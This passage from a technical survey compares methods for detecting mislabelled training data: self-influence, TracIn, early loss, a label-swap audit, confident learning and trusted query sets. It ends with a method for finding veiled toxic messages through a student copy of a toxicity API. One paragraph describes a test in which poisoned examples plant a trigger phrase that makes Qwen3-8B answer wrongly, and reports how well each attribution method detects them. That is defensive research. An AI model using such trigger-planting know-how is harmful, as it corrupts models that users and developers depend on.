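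Most of the labels in the table below came from people. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N add human annotations to the images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-10N has several label sets of different quality. The figures are AUROCs for separating wrong labels from right ones.

| Network and labels | Wrong | Loss, epoch 40 | Self-influence, epoch 40 | TracIn, five checkpoints | Loss, epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
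| ViT-S, CIFAR-10N, cleanest set | 8.3% | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10N, middle set | 16.5% | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.985 | 0.993 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10N, noisiest set | 39.4% | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.934 | 0.980 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10, random errors | 20.3% | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10, random errors | 58.4% | 0.757 | 0.734 | 0.842 | 0.992 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.920 | 0.932 |
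| ConvNeXt-T, CIFAR-10N, noisiest set | 39.4% | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.948 | 0.981 |
| ConvNeXt-T, CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.918 | 0.917 |

On the final model, self-influence and loss never differ by more than 0.023. When the model fits a wrong label, the example's loss and gradient shrink together, so the gradient norm can't be used to find wrong labels that the loss no longer identifies.

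Earlier checkpoints restore most of the separation between wrong and right labels, and TracIn is far better than final-model self-influence in every row. But the plain loss after two epochs beats TracIn in seven of the eight rows and is 0.001 behind in the other. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, TracIn misorders 6.6% of the pairs of one wrong and one right label, while the two-epoch loss misorders 2.0%.

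In their response to the reviewers, Pruthi and colleagues predicted that any method based on self-influence would do poorly once more than about 30% of labels were wrong. TracIn did drop to 0.842 with 58.4% random errors, but the early loss reached 0.992 on the same pictures, so the errors themselves were still easy to find. TracIn probably did worse because it also adds in the later checkpoints, when the network had fitted some of the wrong labels and its remaining errors were less useful for telling which labels were right.

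Detection depended more on the kind of label error than on the number of errors. Li and colleagues also tried asymmetric noise, which changes 40% of the labels in a class to one similar class, such as deer to horse. On CIFAR-100, TracIn reached only 0.709 with this noise, compared with 0.918 when 60% of the labels were wrong at random. Self-influence on the final model reached 0.584, not far above chance. On CIFAR-10, where only five of the ten classes had labels changed this way, TracIn reached 0.909 and final-model self-influence reached 0.822.

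A calculation shows why such errors are harder to find. Suppose a network can't distinguish the mislabelled pictures in a class from the rest, so it predicts the mixture of labels in that class's training data.

| 40% of the class has moved to | Squared error, right label | Squared error, wrong label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 other classes, equally | 0.16 | 1.35 | 8.4 |
| One similar class | 0.32 | 0.72 | 2.3 |

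When the wrong labels are all the same class, the network learns to predict them, and its error on a wrong label becomes similar to its error on a right one. Li and colleagues don't report the early loss for asymmetric noise, but this problem would affect it too.

### The pattern of the gradient

Self-influence also ignores a gradient's direction because it uses only the squared length, an objection Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) raise in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*. It will miss a mislabelled example with a short gradient, even if that gradient points against those of the clean examples.

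The alternative method updates the model on the examples of interest and records how much the loss on each training example changes. The paper tested it on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images after assigning random classes to 20% of them. A reviewer would have had to check 75% of the images to find 80% of the wrong labels with influence functions, but far fewer with the new method. The paper does not report TracIn's accuracy on this task. After one small step on a single example, the change in that example's own loss is proportional to its squared gradient norm. Any advantage over the gradient norm must therefore come from larger or repeated steps, or from updating on many examples together.

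George and colleagues' survey describes another detector, which uses the gradient's direction explicitly. It takes the cosine similarity between an example's gradient and the average gradient of a minibatch that doesn't contain the example. A low or negative value means that the example pushes the model in a different direction from most of the data.

Li and colleagues use neither the length of the gradient nor its signs. They look at which parameters the gradient is concentrated on. Their method, the label-swap audit, needs only the final model, the training examples and their recorded labels:

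1. Compute each example's gradient with its recorded label, take the absolute value of every entry and divide by their sum. The result is the example's gradient allocation, the share of the total that falls on each parameter.
2. Average the allocations of all the examples recorded under each class.
3. Compare an example's allocation with these averages by cosine similarity, leaving the example out of its own class's average. Find the closest class other than the recorded one.
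4. Compute the example's gradient again with that class as its label, and from it a second allocation.
5. For each of the two labels, take the similarity to that label's class average and subtract the highest similarity to any other class average. This difference is the margin.
6. Flag the example if the margin is larger with the substitute label than with the recorded one.

The audit has no cut-off to tune, and the substitute label also serves as a proposed correction. To rank examples instead of flagging them yes or no, a reviewer can sort by the second margin minus the first.

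Dividing by the sum preserves the signal as gradients shrink. If an example's gradient is (−4, 1, 5) early in training and (−0.004, 0.001, 0.005) at the end, its squared norm falls from 42 to 0.000042, but its allocation is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) both times. Real gradients shrink less evenly, but the layer's inputs still reflect what is in the picture, and the errors that flow back still reflect the label. A cat labelled "dog" combines a cat's inputs with a dog's error pattern, which matches neither class average. Relabelling it "cat" makes both parts match the cat average.

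On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the audit of the fitted ViT-S model reached an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.747 for self-influence on the same model and layers. It flagged 72% of the wrong labels with a precision of 0.97, but only 45% on CIFAR-100N, with a precision of 0.96. About a third of the wrong CIFAR-100N labels were for a close relative of the true class, such as another kind of tree, and the audit caught 28% of these, compared with 54% of the rest. Where the true class was known, the proposed label was correct for 39% to 93% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset and network, with a median of 73%.

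The ablations complicate the objection about direction, because direction in the ordinary sense was not what self-influence lacked in this experiment. Keeping the signs of the gradient entries, with the same normalisation, lowered the AUROC on the fitted model from 0.965 to 0.765. Removing the normalisation but keeping the absolute values lowered it to 0.784. The choice of layers also mattered. Across 11 ViT-S settings, the mean AUROC of an audit restricted to the classifier head fell from 0.957 after two epochs to 0.654 on the fitted model, while the last four blocks together gave 0.958. When only a fitted model is available, it is therefore better to compute the allocations below the last layer.

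Wrong labels were much harder to find in text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two language models often adapted as classifiers, on four tasks: sorting news by topic (with labelling errors made by people), judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting questions that mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Between 37% and 40% of the labels were wrong.

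| Task | RoBERTa: final self-influence | RoBERTa: label-swap | RoBERTa: TracIn | DeBERTa: final self-influence | DeBERTa: label-swap | DeBERTa: TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.538 | 0.765 | 0.845 | 0.474 | 0.716 | 0.841 |
| Film reviews | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.679 | 0.578 | 0.703 | 0.706 |
| Matching questions | 0.596 | 0.714 | 0.683 | 0.502 | 0.645 | 0.591 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.565 | 0.713 | 0.838 | 0.537 | 0.816 | 0.818 |

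Final-model self-influence is close to useless here. TracIn scored higher than the label-swap audit in six of these eight cases, and also on the news task with a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B (0.838 against 0.775). Across all nine cases, TracIn averaged 0.760 and the audit 0.723, a difference that was not statistically significant. On text, the audit flagged few examples, usually between 1% and 12% of the data.

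Saved checkpoints help someone checking messages more than a cleverer analysis of the final model would. Even so, with an AUROC of 0.68 on film reviews, the person checking would still have to read many correctly labelled examples.

### Confident learning

Confident learning, the best-known alternative, finds wrong labels without gradients by using a model's predictions on examples it hasn't trained on. *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced the method, and Northcutt and colleagues used it to find the candidate errors in their ten datasets.

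The usual procedure divides the data into four parts and trains four models, each on three parts, to predict the fourth. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) gives the reason for the extra training, which is that a model's predictions on its own training examples would be overconfident. Each class $j$ then gets a threshold $t_j$, the average probability $\hat p_j$ that the models give to class $j$ over the $n_j$ examples labelled $j$:

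$$t_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\ \text{labelled}\ j}\hat p_j(x)$$

An example labelled $i$ counts as a likely $j$ if $\hat p_j(x)\ge t_j$. If it passes the thresholds for several classes, it is assigned to the most probable of those classes. Examples assigned to a class other than their label are suspected label errors, and counting them for each pair of classes gives an estimate of which classes annotators confuse and how often.

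Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for offensive messages and 0.9 for harmless ones. A message labelled harmless becomes a suspect if its predicted probability of being offensive is 0.85, but not if it is 0.7, even though offensive is still the more likely class. The separate thresholds allow for some classes being harder for the models to recognise.

Li and colleagues ran confident learning on the ViT-S datasets. The table compares the AUROC of confident learning, TracIn and the label-swap audit. CIFAR-10H contains labels from individual annotators, and Food-101N contains web pictures of dishes labelled with the search terms used to find them.

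| Labels | Wrong | TracIn | Confident learning | Label-swap, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, cleanest set | 8.3% | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest set | 39.4% | 0.934 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 58.4% | 0.842 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10H | 5.2% | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.900 |
| Food-101N | 19.2% | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.876 |
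| CIFAR-10, similar classes | 20.1% | 0.909 | 0.919 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes | 39.9% | 0.709 | 0.691 | 0.935 |

Over the 11 settings without asymmetric noise, confident learning averaged 0.969, the label-swap audit 0.958 and TracIn 0.934. Confident learning scored higher than TracIn in all 11. The label-swap audit did best when many labels were wrong at random or had been changed to a similar class. TracIn scored higher than the audit on CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-100N and the two cleaner CIFAR-10N sets, all of which contain real human errors. Over all 22 combinations of network and labels, the audit averaged 0.949 and TracIn 0.935, but the difference was not significant.

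The methods differ more in what they require.

| Method | What it requires | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss | One early checkpoint | One forward pass |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | One forward and backward pass for each checkpoint |
| Label-swap | Final model only | Three forward and backward passes, 14 seconds for 5,000 pictures |
| Confident learning | The training recipe and all the data | Four more training runs, about 23 minutes |

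Based on the same timings, TracIn with five checkpoints should take less than half a minute on 5,000 pictures, so computing time is no reason to prefer the label-swap audit at this scale. The choice depends instead on whether anybody saved the checkpoints that TracIn needs. The audit also suits data that its owner can't share, because the owner can compute the only numbers an outside auditor needs, which are 24 per picture in a ten-class problem.

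Li and colleagues then removed the suspected examples and retrained ViT-S from the same starting point. The first column below shows the average share of removed examples that had wrong labels, and the other columns show test accuracy.

| Removed before retraining | Wrong labels among those removed | Noisiest CIFAR-10N | Average of 11 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 72.1% | 77.3% |
| Random examples | – | 73.0% | 77.5% |
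| Highest loss, final model | 75.3% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Label-swap flags | 93.7% | 89.1% | 90.2% |
| Confident learning flags | 84.6% | 90.5% | 90.3% |

The first three removals in the table are the same size. Confident learning removed up to 2.8 times as many examples as the audit, including more with correct labels, but the retrained models were equally accurate. Across both networks, removing the examples the audit flagged raised accuracy in all 22 settings, by 11.6 points on average and by up to 47. On clean data, the audit removed at most 1.2% of the examples and accuracy changed by no more than 0.13 points.

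The size of these gains depends partly on the baseline, because training continued well past the point where test accuracy peaked. Stopping earlier would have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues did not retrain after removing TracIn's top-ranked examples or those with the highest early loss, so the experiment doesn't show how the gains from either would compare.

### What does summing gradients add to early loss?

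Zhu and Cangelosi recommend self-influence over simpler measures such as the loss, arguing that it has a basis in the theory of training. But Li and colleagues found that one early forward pass did better than five sets of gradients on nearly every image dataset where they compared the two, which is hard to reconcile with that advice. A forward pass also takes less computation. For a mid-sized vision model, Ko and colleagues found that computing a gradient took up to 10.9 times as long and 5.4 times as much memory as a forward pass.

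The strongest argument for summing over checkpoints is that nobody knows in advance which one is best. Epoch 2 worked because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. By then, ViT-S already agreed with 98.9% of clean CIFAR-10 labels, so most of its disagreements on noisy data were with wrong labels. On CIFAR-10H, a much smaller training set, it still disagreed with 27% of the labels after two epochs, although only 5.2% of all the labels were wrong. A network that starts from random parameters, like the ResNet-56 of 2020, would need more training before its disagreements were useful for finding wrong labels. Labels in different classes also become easy to check at different points in training, as the 2020 checkpoints showed.

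But this is a reason to use several checkpoints, which a reviewer can do without gradients. George and colleagues classify detectors by what they measure and how they combine the measurements. In their scheme, TracIn and a method called area under the margin differ only in what they sum over training. TracIn sums the loss gradient, while area under the margin sums the gap between the model's score for the recorded label and its highest score for any other class.

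Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested another sum of this kind in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*. They took the uncertainty of the model's prediction at each epoch, made it positive if the predicted class matched the label and negative if it didn't, and added up the results. They measured success with F1, which combines precision and recall. When 20% of labels were changed to classes that a network tends to confuse with the correct ones, the sum over 150 epochs reached an F1 of 59.4% on pictures of skin lesions, compared with 48.2% for a single reading halfway through training and 44.6% for one at the end. On prostate tissue the figures were 78.2%, 60.1% and 56.3%. The halfway reading, at epoch 75, is not from an early checkpoint, so these results don't contradict the success of the loss at epoch 2.

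On the human errors of CIFAR-100N, their score reached 81.4%, area under the margin 74.5% and confident learning 67.6%. They did not include TracIn.

Summing the loss over the same checkpoints as TracIn and comparing the two rankings would settle the matter. Li and colleagues had everything they needed to do this but reported the loss only at single checkpoints. They also gave no early-loss AUROCs for text, where TracIn did best relative to the other scores. Until somebody makes that comparison, a reviewer with saved checkpoints should start with the loss at an early one. Training accuracy on the recorded labels is a useful check, since a figure close to 100% on data known to contain errors means the model has already fitted the errors. Gradient products are easier to justify when the query is a different example, because their sign then shows whether the two examples help or hinder each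 other, which the loss on a single example cannot show.

### Do the rankings hold up when training is repeated?

A ranking is of little use if another training run would produce a different one. Researchers had already found this problem with influence functions between different examples. When they changed the random seed or batch size, the lists of the most influential 10% shared at most a third of their examples.

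Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, found that self-influence was much steadier. They trained the same model twice with different batch sizes, data orders and initial parameters, then compared the two rankings. They did this for two models. LongT5 answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and the other model translated German into English using Paracrawl, a very noisy collection of sentence pairs from the web. The influence functions in the table used a newer approximation of the inverse Hessian.

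| Score and layers | Questions: overlap of top 10% | Questions: rank correlation | Translation: overlap of top 10% | Translation: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, first layers | 80% | 0.94 | 63% | 0.87 |
| TracIn, last layers | 87% | 0.95 | 65% | 0.90 |
| Influence functions, first layers | 78% | 0.78 | 41% | 0.73 |
| Influence functions, last layers | 88% | 0.93 | 51% | 0.73 |

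TracIn was at least as stable as influence functions in nearly every comparison. Changing the model itself had a larger effect. For influence functions on the last layers, the overlap fell from 88% to 42% between the base and large versions of LongT5, and the rank correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.43. On the first layers, the overlap fell only to 68%. Bejan and colleagues did not run this test with TracIn. The models date from 2023 or earlier, but it is still sensible not to assume that a self-influence ranking computed on a small model will apply to a larger one.

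A stable score can still be inaccurate. For example, a score that ranked questions by length would be perfectly stable. To test accuracy, Bejan and colleagues shuffled the answers to 10% of the questions and checked where these errors ranked. They found 94% of them in the top 30% of the ranking, but only 29% in the top 20%. They suspect that other unusual examples already in the data ranked highest.

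Among 205 questions that experts had reviewed, none of the naturally occurring wrong labels ranked in the top 20%, and most were in the lower and middle parts of the ranking. One possible reason is that many questions in this dataset correctly have no answer, so a wrong "no answer" label looks like thousands of right ones and the model can fit it without memorising it. The sample is small, and the scores came from influence functions, not TracIn.

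## Finding wrong labels with a trusted set

Self-influence picks out examples that the model had to learn individually, so it does poorly at finding a mistake that many examples share. A reviewer who can check a few hundred labels can instead build a trusted set of correctly labelled examples and use each one as a query. The suspects are the training examples that made the model worse at predicting the trusted labels.

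### Scoring and ranking

For trusted examples $v_1,\dots,v_m$, a training example's score is its average TracInCP score:

$$S(z)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{TracInCP}(z,v_j)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,g_{t_i}(z)\cdot\bar g_{t_i}$$

Here $\bar g_{t_i}$ is the average gradient of the trusted examples at checkpoint $i$. Averaging the gradients before multiplying gives the same result as averaging the scores, so each training example needs only one product per checkpoint, however large the trusted set is. The reviewer then reads the training examples in order, starting with the most negative score. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) uses this order to check between 5% and 30% of the training data. It also compares this order with ranking the examples by their loss, which it describes as a simple but effective baseline.

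Averaging over many queries keeps some correct but unusual examples from being flagged as mislabelled. A correctly labelled truck that looks like a car may be a strong opponent of a trusted car, but it is also a proponent of trusted trucks, and the two effects partly cancel. A car mislabelled as a truck opposes the trusted cars but is only a weak proponent of the trusted trucks, so less of its negative influence cancels.

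The trusted examples should stay out of the training data. If the model trains on them, it will fit their labels, and their loss gradients will shrink.

### What self-influence misses

This example again uses a class whose wrong labels all name one similar class, so the network predicts the mixture. The table compares a training example's squared error, which determines its self-influence, with the product of its error signal and that of a trusted example from the same true class. All the pictures have the same input to the last layer.

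| Share of class mislabelled | Recorded label | Squared error | Product with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Right | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 40% | Wrong | 0.72 | −0.48 |
| 60% | Right | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 60% | Wrong | 0.32 | −0.48 |

When most of a class is mislabelled, self-influence ranks the correctly labelled examples as more suspicious than the mislabelled ones. A trusted example still gives the two groups influence scores of opposite sign, because its label doesn't depend on how most annotators labelled the class. Using a trusted example also avoids the problem Ko and colleagues raised, that self-influence ignores a gradient's direction.

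Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, used the same averaged gradient product two years before TracIn. At every training step, they weighted each example in proportion to its product with a small clean set, or gave it zero weight if the product was negative. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of label noise, each at 40%. In the first, all the wrong labels were a single "background" class, as when annotators overlook something, and the clean set had 100 pictures. In the second, the wrong labels could be any class, and the clean set had 1,000 pictures. The table shows test accuracy.

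| Training method | Errors name one class | Errors name any class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.5% | 68.0% |
| Random weights, no clean pictures | 69.5% | 86.1% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on the clean pictures | 82.8% | 78.7% |
| Weights from gradient products | 86.7% | 86.9% |

When the wrong labels could be any class, random weights worked almost as well as weights based on images with checked labels. Those images helped far more when all the wrong labels were the same class, although fine-tuning on them produced most of the gain.

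In a direct comparison on random errors, self-influence generally did better than a clean validation set. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) tested a relative of TracIn that also uses curvature, with 20% of labels wrong. On CIFAR-100, the top fifth of the self-influence ranking contained 91.4% of the errors, compared with 84.3% for the ranking based on a clean validation set. On ImageNet the figures were 53.6% and 47.2%, and on school maths problems with altered answers they were almost equal. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, found that gradient-based attribution was no better at finding mislabelled examples than gradient length or the similarity of the model's internal representations. Checking labels first to build a trusted set is therefore easiest to justify when a reviewer suspects a systematic error.

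### Choosing what to measure on the trusted examples

The query's loss is only one way to measure how well the model predicts a trusted label. A classifier first computes a score $s_c$ for each class, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For any quantity $B$ that should be high on a trusted example $v$, the effect of training on $z$ is approximately

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla B(w_{t_i},v)\cdot g_{t_i}(z)$$

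Setting $B$ to the negative loss gives ordinary TracInCP. The table shows three choices of $B$ for a trusted example of class $y$, and the gradient of each with respect to the class scores when the model gives the three classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005.

| Quantity | Definition | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Negative loss | $\ln p_y$ | 0.02, −0.015, −0.005 |
| Correct-class score | $s_y$ | 1, 0, 0 |
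| Lead over strongest rival | $s_y-\max_{c\neq y}s_c$ | 1, −1, 0 |

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, separate out the factor that makes the loss gradient of a confident prediction so small:

$$\nabla\big[-\ln p_y\big]=(1-p_y)\,\nabla\left[-\ln\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}\right]$$

The bracket on the right contains the negative log-odds of the correct class. As $p_y$ approaches 1, the factor $1-p_y$ shrinks the loss gradient toward zero. For one query at one checkpoint, this doesn't change the ranking of training examples, because all their scores shrink by the same factor. In an average, however, a trusted example with $p_y = 0.5$ gets 25 times the weight of one with $p_y = 0.98$. The search then depends mostly on the trusted examples whose correct class the model gives a low probability, and on the checkpoints where that probability was lowest.

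The log-odds themselves are another option. They equal the correct-class score minus a smooth maximum of the other scores, so they behave much like the gap between the correct-class score and the highest other score. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses them for most of its classification experiments.

The correct-class score also has a weakness. A training step that raised every class's score by the same amount would count as helpful, even though it left the probabilities unchanged. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which quantity works best.

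### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Li, Zhao and colleagues, who compared gradient steps with the inverse Hessian on clothing pictures, also tested these choices on wrong labels. They trained a ResNet-18 for 40 epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which had random wrong labels. The trusted set was a separate 5,000 images, 500 from each class. TracIn used a checkpoint every ten epochs, and the gradients came from the network's last block and classification layer. They then removed the top tenth of each ranking and retrained. The results below are averages over three training runs, and the last column is the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

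| Method | Quantity | AUPRC | AUROC | Precision at 10% | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product, final model | Loss | 0.401 | 0.653 | 0.511 | +0.62 |
| | Correct-class score | 0.345 | 0.598 | 0.389 | −0.45 |
| | Lead over rival | 0.402 | 0.638 | 0.514 | +0.24 |
| TracIn | Loss | 0.349 | 0.501 | 0.537 | +1.06 |
| | Correct-class score | 0.602 | 0.716 | 0.831 | +3.20 |
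| | Lead over rival | 0.468 | 0.604 | 0.704 | +2.23 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | Loss | 0.535 | 0.759 | 0.651 | +1.40 |
| | Correct-class score | 0.421 | 0.642 | 0.492 | +0.11 |
| | Lead over rival | 0.587 | 0.742 | 0.781 | +2.21 |
| Random order | – | 0.198 | 0.497 | 0.197 | −1.67 |

Switching from the loss to the correct-class score turned TracIn from the worst of the three methods by AUPRC into the best. A reviewer checking its top 4,500 images would have found about 3,740 wrong labels instead of about 2,420. The same switch made the influence function worse. Fading gradients can't fully explain TracIn's improvement, because the other two methods use the same kind of loss gradient on the trusted images and neither benefited from the correct-class score.

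When TracIn was computed with the loss, its AUROC was no better than chance, but more than half of the examples it ranked in the top tenth were mislabelled. Many of the remaining errors must therefore have ranked below most of the correct labels, so checking further down the list would have been a poor use of time.

The accuracy figures are noisy. Removing a random 1% of the images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, while removing a random 5% lowered it by only 0.8, so differences of about a point are weak evidence. TracIn's gain of 3.20 points is large enough to take seriously, and it varied little between runs.

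The correct-class score was also TracIn's best option at every error rate tested, with an AUPRC of 0.329 when 5% of labels were wrong and 0.800 when 40% were. It was also best on three other image networks. No single option was always best for the influence function. The loss worked best at low error rates and on two of the other networks, and the lead over the strongest rival worked best in the other cases. All the label errors were random, and the comparison left out self-influence and early loss. The results can therefore help someone make good use of a trusted set they already have, but they do not show whether creating one is worthwhile.

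### Wrong answers and mismatched explanations

The choice of quantity matters more for language models because many parts of a response can be wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. Each training response gave an explanation and then an answer. The researchers changed the answer to a wrong option in 500 responses and replaced the explanation with one from a different question in another 500. They used 500 clean questions as queries and ranked the training examples with four gradient-based methods, including TracIn and LESS. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.10 for each type of error.

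The best quantity to measure for one type of error worked poorly for the other. For wrong answers, measuring the correct answer's score, or its lead over the strongest competing option, gave AUPRCs of 0.64 to 0.94, while measuring the loss on the explanation gave 0.11 to 0.13. For mismatched explanations, the gradient product on the final model reached 0.596 with the explanation loss but 0.242 with the answer's lead. The pattern was the same on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

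Averaging the loss over the whole response does not solve the problem. It detected mismatched explanations better than wrong answers, probably because the answer is a single letter in a response of several sentences. Yu and colleagues found a similar dilution when they traced invented facts to the documents a model had learned them from. In one test, the gradient product recovered 1% of the right documents when the ordinary loss was averaged over every token. Using log-odds instead raised this to 35%, and also counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%. If a dataset has both answers and explanations, it makes sense to rank the two separately.

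### What a trusted set costs

Checking the labels is the most time-consuming part. At the pace of the volunteers who checked RVL-CDIP, seven people would need about nine days for 5,000 items. Much smaller sets have worked with related methods. Ren and colleagues lost only about 2 points of accuracy with 15 clean pictures and gained nothing beyond 100. *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found corrupted examples reasonably well with 100 to 400 checked examples, and with only 10 on one dataset. Neither used TracIn, and a set of 15 can hardly represent many classes or kinds of mistake.

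The checked labels can also be used to train a model directly. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the clean images matched their method once there were about 1,000 of them. *CAVA* (2026) deals with labels that name a class an image does *not* belong to. Its more elaborate score, based on 2,000 checked images, found the errors no better than an ordinary classifier fitted to the same images. That classifier is an easy baseline to try before computing training gradients.

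### Gaps in the trusted set

Leaving a class out does more than hide its errors. Take the correct-class score, the last layer only, and a trusted set with equal numbers from each class. If the model divides its probability between an example's recorded label $a$ and one rival $r$, the score is proportional to

$$(1-p_a)\left(x\cdot\bar x_a-x\cdot\bar x_r\right)$$

where $x$ is the example's input to the layer and $\bar x_a$ and $\bar x_r$ are the average inputs of the trusted examples in each class. The score is negative when the example looks more like the rival class than its own. If the trusted set has no examples of a class, that class's term disappears.

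Suppose a cat picture has a similarity of 10 to trusted cats and 6 to trusted dogs, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8.

| Recorded label | Trusted cats and dogs | Trusted dogs only |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (right) | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Dog (wrong) | −3.2 | 4.8 |

If the trusted set contains no cats, the correctly labelled cat looks suspicious and the mislabelled one looks helpful. Removing the examples that look suspicious would then discard good examples of a class that may already be rare. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) found related problems across nine datasets and six ways of scoring data. The scores could undervalue under-represented groups, and selecting data by them could worsen class imbalance.

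The trusted examples should also come from the same source as the training data. Li and colleagues at Sydney estimated the label error rate in a training set by measuring how often a model disagreed with the labels of held-out CIFAR-10 images. When they added visual noise to the held-out images, the estimates rose to 13–19 points above the true rate, although the training labels had not changed.

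A trusted set can cover every class and still miss the situation in which an error matters. In another test, Li, Zhao and colleagues included 500 poisoned examples that taught Qwen3-8B to answer wrongly when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. TracIn found the poisoned examples with an AUPRC of 0.872 when the queries contained the phrase and asked for the wrong answer. When the queries were ordinary questions with correct answers, the three other gradient methods scored between 0.09 and 0.14, close to the chance level of 0.10, and TracIn scored 0.061 when it measured the correct answer's lead. A score that far below chance means that most of the poisoned examples were in the lower half of the list, among the opponents of the correct answers, so reading the list from the bottom would have found some of them.

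## Finding covert offences from a few known cases

The queries that exposed the poisoned examples were themselves examples of the mistake that the poisoning had caused. Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, had already applied this idea to offensive messages. They start with a few covert offences that a toxicity detector passes as harmless, then use gradient products to look for more among the other messages it passed. Pruthi and colleagues describe this as a kind of active learning that uses a handful of hard examples to find more.

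Covert offences are hard to collect. Many are jokes that rely on a stereotype, remarks that imply an insult, or code words. A random sample of posts contains very few, and untrained annotators may overlook them because of their own biases. Han and Tsvetkov argue that a platform could still gather a small set from user reports, and their method needs fewer than a hundred examples.

### Copying a classifier that outsiders can't inspect

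Their detector was the Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that gives a message a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Outsiders can send it messages but can't see its parameters or training data, so they can't compute its gradients. Han and Tsvetkov therefore trained a copy, which they call a student model:

1. Collect a pool of messages and label each one offensive or harmless according to Perspective.
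2. Fine-tune a student on those labels. They used BERT-base, trained it for three epochs and saved a checkpoint after each, which took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.
3. Take known covert offences from outside the pool as queries, and give them the wrong label "harmless".
4. Compute each query's gradient product with every training message, add up the products over the three checkpoints with equal weights, and rank the messages.
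5. Average each message's rank over all the queries, and re-annotate messages from the top of the combined list.

The pool came from the corpus in *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), built from 44,671 posts on Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Crowd workers had judged whether each post was offensive and which group it targeted. Han and Tsvetkov selected three kinds of post.

| Kind | Annotators' judgement | Perspective score | Training | Test |
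|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert offences | Offensive, with a target group | Lowest available, average 0.17 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | Not offensive | Lowest available, average 0.17 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Overt offences | Offensive | Above 0.8 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The student model was trained on 10,000 messages labelled harmless, and a fifth of those labels were wrong. Another 100 covert offences served as queries. The covert offences had an average Perspective score of 0.17, the same as 10,000 random Reddit posts, so by that measure they looked like ordinary conversation.

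On the test messages, the student correctly classified 97.2% of the overt offences and 99.6% of the harmless messages, but only 1.2% of the covert offences. It had reproduced Perspective's failure on covert offences as well as its accuracy on the other messages. However, Perspective was easy to copy on this pool, which excluded offensive posts with middling scores. A real platform would have many of them.

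Because the gradients are computed on the student, the ranking can find errors in the labels that Perspective gave to the pool, but not in the data that Jigsaw used to train Perspective. Correcting the labels improves only the student.

### Why the queries carry the wrong label

The query should pair a known offence with the label "harmless", because the aim is to explain why the student makes that prediction. The query's proponents are then the training messages that pushed the student towards the mistake. Covert offences in the pool carry the same wrong label, and they should be among the strongest proponents if the student processes them similarly to the query.

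At each checkpoint, the gradient product is proportional to the query's error, which is its predicted probability of being offensive minus its label. Correcting the query's label changes the sign of this error, so it would exactly reverse the ranking at a single checkpoint. Over several checkpoints, it also changes how much each one counts. Suppose the predicted probability falls from 0.30 after the first epoch to 0.01 after the third. If the query is labelled inoffensive (0), the error gives the first checkpoint 30 times as much weight as the third. If it is labelled offensive (1), the errors are -0.70 and -0.99, which give the third checkpoint about 1.4 times as much weight as the first.

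| Query's label | Error, epoch 1 | Error, epoch 2 | Error, epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Offensive (right) | −0.70 | −0.95 | −0.99 |

If we ignore other changes in the gradients, the wrong label gives the first checkpoint 30 times the weight of the last, while the right label gives the last checkpoint slightly more weight than the first. Early checkpoints usually separate wrong labels from right ones better, so the wrong label may have a small practical advantage as well as being easier to interpret. Han and Tsvetkov don't report results with the right label.

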